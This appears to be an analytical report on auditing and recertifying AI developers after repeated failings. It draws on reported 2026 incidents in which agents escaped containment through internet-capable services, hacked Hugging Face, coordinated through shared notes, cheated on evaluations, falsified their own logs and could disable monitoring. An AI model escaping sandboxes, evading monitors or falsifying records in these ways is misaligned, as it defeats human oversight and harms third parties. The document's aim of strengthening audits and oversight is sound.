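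If an auditor found a factory's fire exit locked last year, this year's auditor can try the door to see whether the problem was fixed. A developer usually repairs a model by training it further, and can judge the result only by testing it again. The training may have removed the fault, or it may have taught the model to behave well only on cases like those in the audit report.

Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then began to misbehave more widely. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

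Kaplan's experiments show that a model's settings can hide a fault too. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One of the models reasons before it answers. Even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful, its answers on Kaplan's tests looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice grew. An auditor should therefore test a repaired model with reasoning both on and off, particularly if customers can change the setting.

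Later training may also undo a real repair. Kaplan cites research in which further training on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. A fault repaired in March could return with an update in June, even if nobody was careless.

A retest should include the original failing cases, because if the model fails them again, the repair has not worked. Passing them proves little, so the auditor also needs cases the developer has never seen. Someone outside the developer should write these after the repair is finished, and should vary the setting as well as the wording. If the model failed in chat, some of the new cases should test it as an agent. Once the developer has seen the new cases, the next retest needs a fresh set.

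The number of new test cases an auditor needs to check a fix depends on how often the fault occurred. Suppose a model deleted files without permission in 2% of realistic tests and, after retraining, passes 100 new ones. An unrepaired model would also pass all 100 about 13% of the time. The auditor needs about 150 independent cases without a failure to be reasonably sure that the rate fell, and about 1,500, by the rule of three, to show that it is now below 0.2%.

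### The same failing in a successor model

Developers often replace a faulty model instead of repairing it. The new model has different weights and may respond differently to every prompt in the old report, so an auditor needs some way other than rerunning those prompts to decide whether a fault has recurred.

In Facchini's study, the successors had the same bias as the models they replaced, but its size and form had changed. One successor showed the bias in whether it invested, rather than in how much. If the first audit had defined the failing as "offers less money to founders from ordinary universities", an auditor who checked only investment amounts could have missed it in the successor.

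A failing is better defined by the requirement it breaks and the kind of behaviour involved. If a model contacted servers it was not permitted to reach, and its successor does the same through a different tool, that should count as a repeat. If the successor does so in 0.3% of tests instead of 1%, the repeat is less serious but still counts. If the successor instead deletes a customer's files, that is a new failing, even though both behaviours break a general promise to keep agents under control.

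The definition can also be too broad. If the failing were defined as "gives unsafe answers", almost any two faults would match. The first auditor should therefore write the definition into the original report, before anyone knows how the successor behaves. Usama and Qadir want developers to declare an update's scope before training for much the same reason. A later auditor could still argue that the definition was poor, but would have to do so openly.

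The auditor needs to run the same tests on the old and new models, because an easier test could look like an improvement in the model. Developers should therefore keep retired models available to auditors, at least while a finding against them is open. Charnock and colleagues likewise recommend stable access to superseded models so that others can repeat an evaluation. The auditor should also test the old model twice, as Kaplan does, to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

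Some failings may have a cause that most developers share. Facchini found the preference for elite universities in all 16 rounds of testing, across models from five providers, which suggests a shared source such as similar training data. A shared source would not excuse a developer from a repeat finding, but it affects which corrective actions are sensible. A company that cannot train the bias out could remove the university's name before the application reaches the model.

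### What an auditor can still check as in a factory

Much of an audit does not depend on how a model behaves. A factory's batch records show which materials it used, who approved them and which machine processed them. A developer can keep similar records of the data and settings for each training run, the model versions that resulted and who approved a release. Auditors can check the dates and signatures in these records against the company's rules without knowing how the model works.

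Access controls are just as familiar. The auditor can compare the list of people who can copy the weights with the current staff list, and ask why any former employee still has a working password. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer may protect its public service well but its stored weights badly, and that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any of the public service's safeguards.

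Auditors can also check incident logs and release decisions much as they would in a factory. Sampling is less of a problem for these records than for a model, because a company has a limited number of releases, accounts and incidents in a year, and an auditor can often examine all of them.

These checks are also the easiest to repeat. A finding such as "nobody reviewed the alarms at weekends" still means the same thing after the model has changed three times, so a second auditor can tell whether it has happened again.

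### Should organisations or models hold the certificate?

These differences give some support for certifying only organisations. A developer lasts longer than a model version, and only the developer can find and remove the cause of a failing. If each model had its own certificate, a developer could escape a bad record by retiring the model.

A manufacturer can have an approved management system and still sell an unsafe product, as PIP did with its breast implants. Customers also want to know how often the model they use fails.

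It is better to certify the organisation but make the certificate depend partly on tests of its models. Each test result would be published as a dated statement about one version and configuration, not as a finding that the model is safe. For example, it might state that in March a particular version passed 3,000 independent cases drawn from customers' requests, so its failure rate on such requests was probably below 0.1%. The statement would lapse when the developer changed the model, but the organisation's certificate and its open findings would remain. If successive models failed in the same way, the certifier would have to ask whether the developer's procedures were working at all.

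Certifying a model by itself makes more sense when the model is frozen and used for one narrow task. For example, a hospital might sort X-rays with a fixed copy of a model on its own computers. The hospital controls every change to the model and can compare its answers with doctors' answers. An audit of that model could stay accurate for years if the patients and the X-ray machines did not change much.

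## What do the incidents of 2026 show about repeated failings?

In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into real organisations' systems during tests, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet from closed environments at least three times. An auditor who treated these incidents as audit findings would have to rely mainly on the developers' own reports, one short outside investigation and the claims in a lawsuit. From these sources, the auditor could identify some repeated failings at OpenAI but could conclude much less about Anthropic, Meta and Google.

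### OpenAI's incidents in order

The dates up to August come mostly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and its accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date of the August restart. The June entry is an allegation from California's complaint, as summarised in International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

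| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet through an internal software service. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed such activity |
| June | OpenAI models allegedly accessed non-public data from Australian government websites |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
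| 5–6 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the internal service, and rebuilt it |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | After a new alert, OpenAI began stopping the evaluation and linked its agents to the breach |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
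| 28 August | OpenAI started the largest run |
| 20 September | An agent in a training run reached the internet |
| By 25 September | OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |
| 28 September | The press reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October |
| Early October | OpenAI reported that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to California's complaint |
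| 16 November | California sued OpenAI |

OpenAI will not end the September pause until it has confirmed that the gap is closed and attacked its own system again in tests, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It will not resume training the model that escaped.

### A repair that lasted two days

The July breach repeated an earlier failing. In May, agents discovered that they could leave notes for one another in the internal service that supplied them with software, and that the service could fetch things from the internet for them. The people who later led the incident response did not know about the notes or understand what they meant.

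On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed a password that the agents shared and blocked the weakness they had used to take control. It restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Agents got back on the internet through a different weakness in the same service just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. Within days they were running programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and had copied some of its private code.

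In an ISO audit, the July repair would count as a correction, not a corrective action. It removed the weakness that staff had found, but agents still relied on a service that could reach the internet, and nobody had dealt with how the agents worked together.

OpenAI's technical report attributes the breach to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The word "rare" is hard to accept because all three were present on 12 May, when an agent could not get a file it needed and left a note asking other agents for it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. OpenAI now agrees that some of them should have prompted an earlier response.

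Monitoring also failed. OpenAI used software to scan models' written-out reasoning for signs of misbehaviour in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. The company estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because by then OpenAI had studied the incident and knew what to look for.

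### The August measures and the September escape

OpenAI's plan in August had four parts: stronger isolation, wider monitoring, more training to keep models within bounds, and a clearer response to incidents. Under one new rule, staff who receive an alert of the highest severity are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

The agent that escaped on 20 September was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned nothing useful, the agent found a supporting service in the training environment that could reach the live internet, through which it sent questions to a public chatbot. The reported consequences were trivial compared with July's.

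OpenAI detected the September escape much faster than the July breach. In July, 11 days passed between the agents' first internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to the breach. In September, monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

But the run did not shut down automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after someone acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's examples of the most severe alerts include violations of a critical security boundary. If this alert belonged in that group, staff took about five times as long as the August rule allowed.

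An auditor could fairly record two repeated failings. The first concerns containment. The September gap was new, but as in May and July, the agent got out through a supporting service that could reach the internet. The August plan had been to isolate, restrict or replace such services. The second concerns the decision to stop a run. On-call staff had let a suspicious run continue in June, and the August plan was meant to make clear who could end one.

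OpenAI could reply that the plan was unfinished. In late August it said that some research was resuming under the new controls while other work still needed upgrades. Medical-device auditors would not normally record a repeat while an accepted plan is on schedule. However, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after July proved insufficient. To settle this, an auditor would need to know which controls OpenAI had declared complete for this run before it began. After the escape, OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers.

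It may also be unreasonable to expect that no agent will ever escape. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). A requirement to detect escapes and stop them within a set time would be more realistic. In September, OpenAI would probably have met the detection part of such a requirement but failed to stop the escape in time.

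Agents also repeatedly looked for ways around their restrictions when they could not complete a task as intended, in May, July and September. The September agent did this even though, according to OpenAI, its training already penalised such behaviour. More training may reduce the behaviour, but METR wants to examine whether training can hide evidence of worse misalignment. A run with no visible attempts would therefore be weak evidence that OpenAI had removed the cause.

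### What METR and Redwood could check

The main outside evidence about July comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

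The auditors had planned to stay for two days. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out how incomplete this was, OpenAI provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check that set, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the relevant message traffic. Other auditors could use the same method, because it tests one set of records against another.

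Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored so that they could cheat to pass it. Some also practised falsifying the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained small, obvious falsifications, and the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Auditors who rely on logs should therefore check whether the agents being audited could have altered them.

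The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded:

- the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards
- the company's own investigation and planned repairs
- how the behaviour arose in training
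- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern

Because of the last exclusion, the best outside evidence about July cannot show whether the breach repeated an earlier failing. The answer depends on OpenAI's own chronology, which Wijk and colleagues did not see before publication and were not asked to confirm.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they note in the report. The security firm CrowdStrike also helped validate OpenAI's findings, but it was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so ISO and IEC would probably class its work as a first-party check.

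METR has since called for outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models involved and their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

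### California's 80 incidents

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. According to the complaint, as reported in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

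Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's published reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. The company said it would continue to work with Bonta's office.

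The figure of 80 is alarming, but it is little evidence of whether the same failings recurred. The cases are losses of control that OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They might be 80 separate failings, or one flaw that affected 80 runs in a week before anyone fixed it. If, for example, 60 occurred before the August measures and 20 afterwards, an auditor would need to know whether the later 20 had the same causes as the earlier ones, and whether OpenAI was by then running more agents or had become better at detecting incidents.

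The suit could still lead to corrective action, because California is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The civil penalties could be minor in comparison. At $2,500 per violation for each defendant, they would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities.

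### One contractor, several developers

Some of the year's incidents happened in tests that outsiders ran. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for AI developers, told OpenAI on 29 July that its models had reached the internet during a hacking exercise. OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been told they had no internet access, but Irregular had misconfigured the environment. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the test.

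Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other labs' models in the same environment. ITPro traced incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to Irregular's misconfigurations. Neither account mentions Google, so neither establishes whether Google's models were involved.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that two Claude models and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident on 9 September.

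The fourth disclosure came after the corrective measures, but the incident itself may have happened before them. If it happened in June and Anthropic found it while reviewing old logs, that would suggest the review was working, whereas an incident in September would suggest the measures had failed. An auditor would need to know both the date and the cause of the incident before calling it a repeat.

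The misconfiguration was partly the fault of Irregular, the contractor, but the developers also had duties because they had chosen Irregular and given it powerful models, with safeguards lowered in OpenAI's case. Their auditors should therefore ask whether anyone had checked that the environment was closed. OpenAI promised to review how it and outside testers agree on isolation, monitoring and stopping rules. Irregular paused the evaluations and added safeguards.

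If each developer had a separate auditor, each auditor might record the same fault as a first finding, and nobody would notice that it had affected several companies. A shared register of supplier failings would help.

The common source also weakens OpenAI's argument that the whole industry has this problem, because incidents in one badly configured environment are not independent examples. But METR's 44 cases involve several developers, so OpenAI is right that it is not alone. The argument helps OpenAI least with the July and September incidents, in which the agents escaped from its own environments.

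The problem at the UK AI Security Institute was different, because it deliberately gave agents internet access in an evaluation that began on 25 July but did not tell them clearly how they could use it. Staff identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's limits. Two involved an OpenAI model and the rest involved another lab's. Staff contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

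### Which failings came back?

An auditor could count an incident as a repeat if it violated the same requirement as an earlier incident.

| Incident | Main failing | Repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Containment, missing monitors, warnings not passed on | Yes, after the repair of 5–6 July |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Containment, slow decision to stop | Yes, after the August measures, some of them unfinished |
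| OpenAI, October disclosure | Agents able to disable monitoring | Same requirement as in July, apparently a different cause |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Agent exceeded its authority in internal tests | Probably, but OpenAI caught it before release |
| Irregular's tests | A supplier's containment | No known earlier case at each developer; repeated across Irregular's clients |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | Unclear limits on agents' authority | A new cause |
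| Anthropic's fourth incident | Not clear | Cannot tell without its date and cause |
| Australian government websites, June | Unauthorised access, as alleged | Cannot tell without its cause |

OpenAI's monitoring is the hardest case to grade. In July the monitors were not running on the evaluation, in September they worked, and in October OpenAI reported that some agents could switch monitoring off. The October failing counts as a repeat if failings are grouped by requirement, but perhaps not if they are grouped by cause, because failing to install a monitor is a different mistake from failing to protect it from the agent. The Associated Press' account of the complaint does not make clear whether agents disabled monitoring or merely could have.

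The case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows why an auditor should record who found a failing. ITPro reports that the agent, like earlier models, went beyond the scope of its tasks. But OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and held the model back, as a safety process should, and nuclear inspectors would give some credit for that.

The public record has the least detail on the 80 cases in California's complaint. To judge them, an auditor would need to know when each began, when staff noticed it, which requirement it broke, what caused it, and when someone verified the fix. If OpenAI was able to count the cases for the attorney general, it probably has at least some of this information.

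## What evidence should restore a certificate after repeated findings?

On 22 October 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not checked this, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. A certifier that had suspended a frontier safety certificate over these findings would now have to decide whether OpenAI's statement was enough to restore it.

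According to Mascellino, the White House accord calls for an internal team and a board committee to make sure that companies remediate any issues found. A company could claim to have done this once it had repaired each fault, even if the faults had returned after every earlier repair. After repeated findings, a certifier should also want evidence that the company removed the cause and that the fault has not returned.

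### From a repair to proof that it worked

METR and Redwood estimated that OpenAI's system was set up to monitor only about 75–94% of internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as powerful, CNA reports. They also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that these findings describe the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and that OpenAI was already expanding it during the exercise.

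The correction would be to connect the missing traffic and lock the two settings. This is necessary, but it fixes only the gaps that somebody found. The Johner Institute, which advises medical device makers, gives fixing a software bug as an example of a correction.

For a corrective action, the developer would have to find out why agents could run without a monitor. If each team had to remember to switch the monitor on, the developer could send all agent traffic through one gateway that blocks unmonitored agents. A memo reminding engineers to register their agents would be much weaker. *Guidance on corrective action and preventive action and related QMS processes* (2010), written by the Global Harmonization Task Force for medical device manufacturers, warns that a new procedure and some training may not be enough to remove a systemic cause. It also asks manufacturers to check whether an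 action covers every affected process and whether it creates new risks. A single gateway does create a new risk, because a fault in it could leave every agent unmonitored.

The developer has to show that a corrective action worked using data gathered over time. The developer and the certifier should agree beforehand what to measure, what result counts as a pass and when the observation period ends. Otherwise the developer could stop measuring as soon as the results looked good. The Global Harmonization Task Force notes that the number of actions a company has opened or closed is not enough to judge whether they worked. For example, a developer that has closed all 40 of its monitoring tickets may still be producing new unmonitored agents every week.

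OpenAI has since published some evidence of its own. By late October, its monitoring covered all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, and every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The company also replayed the July incident with the new monitors running, and the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. In the real incident, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours after that point.

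The replay benefits from hindsight, as did the company's similar estimate in August, and Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that no independent validation has been published. The monitors' quick detection of the September escape is better evidence because nobody staged that escape, though it is only one case. Neither shows whether coverage will remain complete as engineers add new tools.

OpenAI resumed its paused training on 1 October, after 11 days. That is long enough to install a repair and try to break it in tests, but too short to show that it lasts. The company could at least watch the resumed runs closely. A certifier restoring a certificate would be asking outsiders to rely on the repair for years, so it should want more evidence.

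### How much does a clean audit prove?

A clean audit could mean that the developer fixed the fault or that the auditor missed it. The example below uses invented numbers to show how to weigh these explanations.

Let *p* be the probability, before any new audit, that the developer has really fixed the fault. Let *d* be the chance that one audit detects the fault if it is still there. Assume that an auditor never reports a fault that has gone. If the developer fixed it, every audit will be clean. If not, each audit has a 1 − *d* chance of being clean, and *k* independent audits will all be clean with probability (1 − *d*)ᵏ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the fault is fixed after *k* clean audits is

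P(fixed) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)ᵏ).

Repeat findings matter because they lower *p*, the chance that the next repair works. Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude estimate of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failed repairs and no successes, which is 50% for a developer with no record and 20% after three failed repairs. A certifier should raise the estimate if the fourth repair is of a different kind, such as a technical block instead of another memo.

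The table gives the number of clean audits needed to be at least 90% sure that the fault is fixed.

| Chance that one audit detects an unfixed fault | Starting at 50% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 | 35 |
| 40% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 2 | 3 |

With yearly audits and a 40% chance of detection, a developer with three failed repairs would need eight years to regain its certificate, which few people would accept. More frequent audits would shorten the wait, but they add little evidence if each one is unlikely to find the fault. If each audit has a 10% chance of detecting the fault, eight clean audits raise the probability that the latest repair worked from 20% to 37%, and sixteen raise it to 57%. With a 40% chance of detection, eight clean audits raise it to 94%. Money is therefore usually better spent on making each audit more likely to find the fault than on adding audits of the same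 quality.

One objection is that better audits cost more. Five cheap audits, each with a 10% chance of detection, are together about as likely to find a problem as one thorough audit with a 40% chance, but only if the five are independent. Cheap audits are especially unlikely to be independent. If each auditor starts from the monitoring team's own list of agents, all five will miss the agents that are not on it.

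Suppose that 10% of unfixed faults are of a kind that the auditor's method can never detect. However many clean audits follow, the probability that the fault is fixed cannot rise above

*p* / (*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)).

Starting from 20%, that ceiling is 71%, so even a hundred clean audits by the same method would not bring the figure to 90%. A different method, such as matching password records against the monitoring system, could raise it above 71%.

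Independence also fails if the developer knows when auditors are coming and tidies up beforehand, or if two audits are so close together that they cover the same week's records. Repeated tests of a model's behaviour can all miss the same failing if the model detects each time that it is being tested. The formula also holds only if a fixed fault stays fixed, but a new tool or team could bring it back between visits.

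The certifier also needs an estimate of *d*. It could plant harmless test agents without monitors and count how many the auditors find. If they found 8 out of 20, the best estimate would be 40%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 64%. Starting from 20%, the developer might then need from 4 to about 17 clean audits. Planting more agents would narrow the range, if they were as hard to find as real ones.

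### Which numbers should improve?

Between audits, the certifier can look for signs of improvement in the developer's own data. It should measure incidents relative to use, for example as incidents per million actions that agents take with tools, because a developer that runs twice as many agents will probably have more incidents. A developer could still lower this rate by running many trivial tasks, so the certifier should compare rates for similar kinds of work.

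Another problem is that companies can count only the incidents they notice. English regulators have used rates of reported incidents to compare hospitals' safety, according to *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*. But in *Nurses' Perception of Safety Culture in Medical−Surgical Units in Hospitals*, a survey of nurses at four hospitals in Saudi Arabia, half had reported no incidents in the past year. The study suggests that people may have failed to notice or report incidents.

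More incident reports can be a good sign. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents per million agent actions and detects 20% of them, so it reports 20. A year later it has 60 and detects 70%, so it reports 42. Reports have more than doubled, although incidents have fallen by 40%.

More reports can also mean more problems. In *Patient Safety Culture and Its Work-Related Predictors Among Hemodialysis Nurses in Jeddah*, nurses who reported the most incidents were less likely to rate their workplace's safety culture highly than those who reported none. This single survey, taken at one time, cannot establish why. To distinguish more problems from better detection, the certifier needs an estimate of the detection rate, which planted tests can provide here too.

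A developer can also estimate how many incidents occur by sampling instead of waiting for reports. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real transcripts for two kinds of misbehaviour, overselling success and evading monitors, partly to track whether they become more or less common. OpenAI also samples as part of its monitoring. The first layer checks a model's internal activity for worrying patterns, and Diario TI reports that the company sends a random 5% of the traffic this layer does not flag to a second reviewer. If the reviewer found three real problems in that sample, a reasonable estimate for all the unflagged traffic would be about 60, not counting any the reviewer also missed. OpenAI has acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how often its monitoring misses misbehaviour in open-ended use, according to IT Brief UK.

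Time to detection is harder for a developer to distort, as long as it is measured from when the failure began and not from the first alert. But an average over detected incidents leaves out the worst cases, which are the ones nobody detected. The certifier should therefore plant incidents, time how long the developer takes to detect them, and count the misses. It should also measure how long staff take to stop an incident after detecting it, since in September OpenAI was quick to detect an incident but slow to stop it.

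The share of known incidents that the company found itself is a promising measure, but it can overstate how many incidents the company catches. Suppose the company logs 30 incidents in three months, and an auditor who searches separately finds 20, of which 12 are already in the company's log. The company found 30 of the 38 known incidents, or 79%. But it found only 12 of the auditor's 20, or 60%, which is a better estimate of the share it catches. If its 30 incidents are also 60% of the total, there were about 50, including about 12 that neither search found. The true total is probably higher because subtle incidents are hard for both the company and the auditor to find.

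### Would strict withdrawal make developers hide faults?

A developer that expects to lose its certificate after a third finding has a strong reason to prevent one, but also to conceal one. Research on hospitals supports the concern about concealment. *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals* argues that people report errors only where they can do so without blame. In its survey of Lebanese hospitals, staff gave some of their lowest scores to how their employers respond to errors, and most doctors and nurses had reported none in the past year.

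The comparison is limited because the hospital staff feared for themselves, whereas withdrawing a certificate punishes a company. The Gujarat experiment also suggests that leniency has a drawback, since the plants that cut their pollution were the ones with the most to fear.

A company that cares only about its expected costs will disclose a fault if hiding it would cost more on average. Suppose disclosure costs *L*. If the company hides the fault, outsiders discover it with probability *q*, and the company then pays *L* plus an extra penalty *H*. Otherwise it pays nothing. Disclosure is therefore cheaper if *H* is greater than *L*(1 − *q*)/*q*. The extra penalty must be more than 1.5 times the cost of disclosure if outsiders discover 40% of hidden faults, and more than nine times that cost if they discover 10%.

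It is hard to imagine a penalty nine times as severe as losing a certificate, so a scheme that detects failings poorly has to penalize disclosed failings lightly. It could let a developer that reports a failing keep a restricted certificate while fixing it, and withdraw the certificate if the developer conceals a failing or refuses to deal with its cause. The developer should also protect staff who report problems, even when the company faces consequences.

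Such credit for candour can turn into leniency. An unmonitored agent is just as dangerous whether the developer or the auditor found it, and a company could disclose a string of harmless gaps to build up goodwill before a serious one. Ignoring candour would be worse, since outsiders miss so much. The best compromise is to let candour reduce the sanction but not the evidence required to restore the certificate. A developer that reports the failure of its third repair should need as many clean audits as one that was caught, because three repairs have failed in both cases.

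### Who should check the repair?

An auditor who found the earlier failings knows where the records are and can recognise when an old cause has led to a new problem. But that auditor may have accepted the repairs that failed, and may be reluctant to admit the mistake. Returning auditors also tended to report slightly fewer violations in the supply-chain study.

A new auditor is more likely to make different mistakes from the old one, as the formula's independence assumption requires. But newcomers may miss things that their predecessors would have spotted at once. Gradual rotation makes sense for routine audits, but a decision to restore a certificate after repeated failures justifies paying for two teams. The old auditor could check whether the known cause is gone, while a new team uses other records to search for unmonitored agents.

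The new team would need the complete earlier findings. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI received a 61-page report from METR and Redwood after the summer's exercise, while the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. An auditor who had only the public summary could easily record an old weakness as new.

### A developer too important to lose its certificate

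If hospitals, banks and government offices depend on a developer's models, withdrawing its certificate could harm many people who had no part in the failing. The effects could also be irreversible. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its prosecution over Enron, and the Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

But a certificate that nobody dares to withdraw gives customers little assurance, and the largest developers, whose failings could do the most damage, would have the least to fear. A certifier can reduce this problem by restricting new activities and leaving existing services alone. For instance, a suspended developer could continue to serve its current customers but not give its internal agents new powers. Customers' contracts could also give them a fixed period to find another supplier after a withdrawal.

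Corporate monitorships are another way to put pressure on a company without closing it. In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges over its diesel scandal, and its agreement with the Justice Department required an independent monitor for at least three years. The monitor, Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general, reviewed the company's compliance programme, recommended changes and checked what the company did about them. The monitorship ended in September 2020, after he certified that the programme was reasonably designed and implemented to prevent and detect violations of anti-fraud and environmental laws.

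Thompson, Volkswagen's monitor, had to certify that the programme worked in practice as well as on paper, so new policies alone would not have been enough. Volkswagen kept selling cars throughout. His certification did not guarantee that engineers would never cheat again, and the company paid for the monitor, which creates a common conflict of interest. But he had the backing of a prosecutor and a court, which an auditor under the White House accord does not have. Broadband Breakfast lists as an open question whether a Democratic House would pair AI audits with mandatory fixes.

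### A possible route back

The sequence below combines these parts for a developer that still has unmonitored agents after three repairs. It is not an existing scheme, and its numbers are placeholders.

1. The certifier suspends the certificate and bars the developer from giving internal agents new powers. Existing services continue. The developer connects or stops every unmonitored agent it can find.
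2. Within a month, the developer explains in writing why each earlier repair failed and proposes a corrective action. The certifier fixes the pass marks before seeing any results. For example, it might require that no agent in the computing or password records lacks a monitor, and that staff detect 95% of planted incidents within 15 minutes.
3. The previous auditor tries to start an agent without a monitor, using every route that led to an earlier finding and some that the developer has not seen. If one attempt succeeds, the developer returns to step 2.
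4. The certifier grants a provisional certificate for six months, with the restrictions still in place. The developer reports incidents per million agent actions, time to detection and time to stop. An outside team plants incidents to estimate how many the developer misses.
5. During those months, a second audit team makes unannounced audits and varies the records it starts from. If planted agents suggest that each audit has an 80% chance of detecting the fault, three clean audits raise the probability of a real fix from 20% to 97%. If the chance is only 40%, the team improves its methods before it adds more visits.
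6. People who belong to neither audit team decide whether to restore the full certificate. They publish their reasons, any pass marks the developer missed, and the effect of any redactions on the evidence.
7. For two years afterwards, the auditor returns whenever the developer changes how engineers can start agents. If the same cause reappears, the developer goes back to step 1, and Laplace's rule puts the chance that its next repair will work at about 17%.

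Restoring access in stages has some precedent within AI companies. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a model after failures that its tests had not covered. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests and added monitoring, then restored limited access. In August it also used smaller training runs to validate its safeguards while its largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI judged its own evidence in both cases, whereas outsiders would judge the evidence for restoring a certificate.

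Steps 1 to 6 would take most of a year, and the developer would probably replace several models in that time. These replacements matter little for a failing such as unmonitored agents, which does not depend on the model. If the failing were in a model's behaviour, the auditor would need to repeat steps 3 and 5 with unseen tests for each new version, and a developer that released a model every two months might never complete the steps. In that case, the certifier could restore the certificate for the developer's procedures while keeping the finding about its models open.
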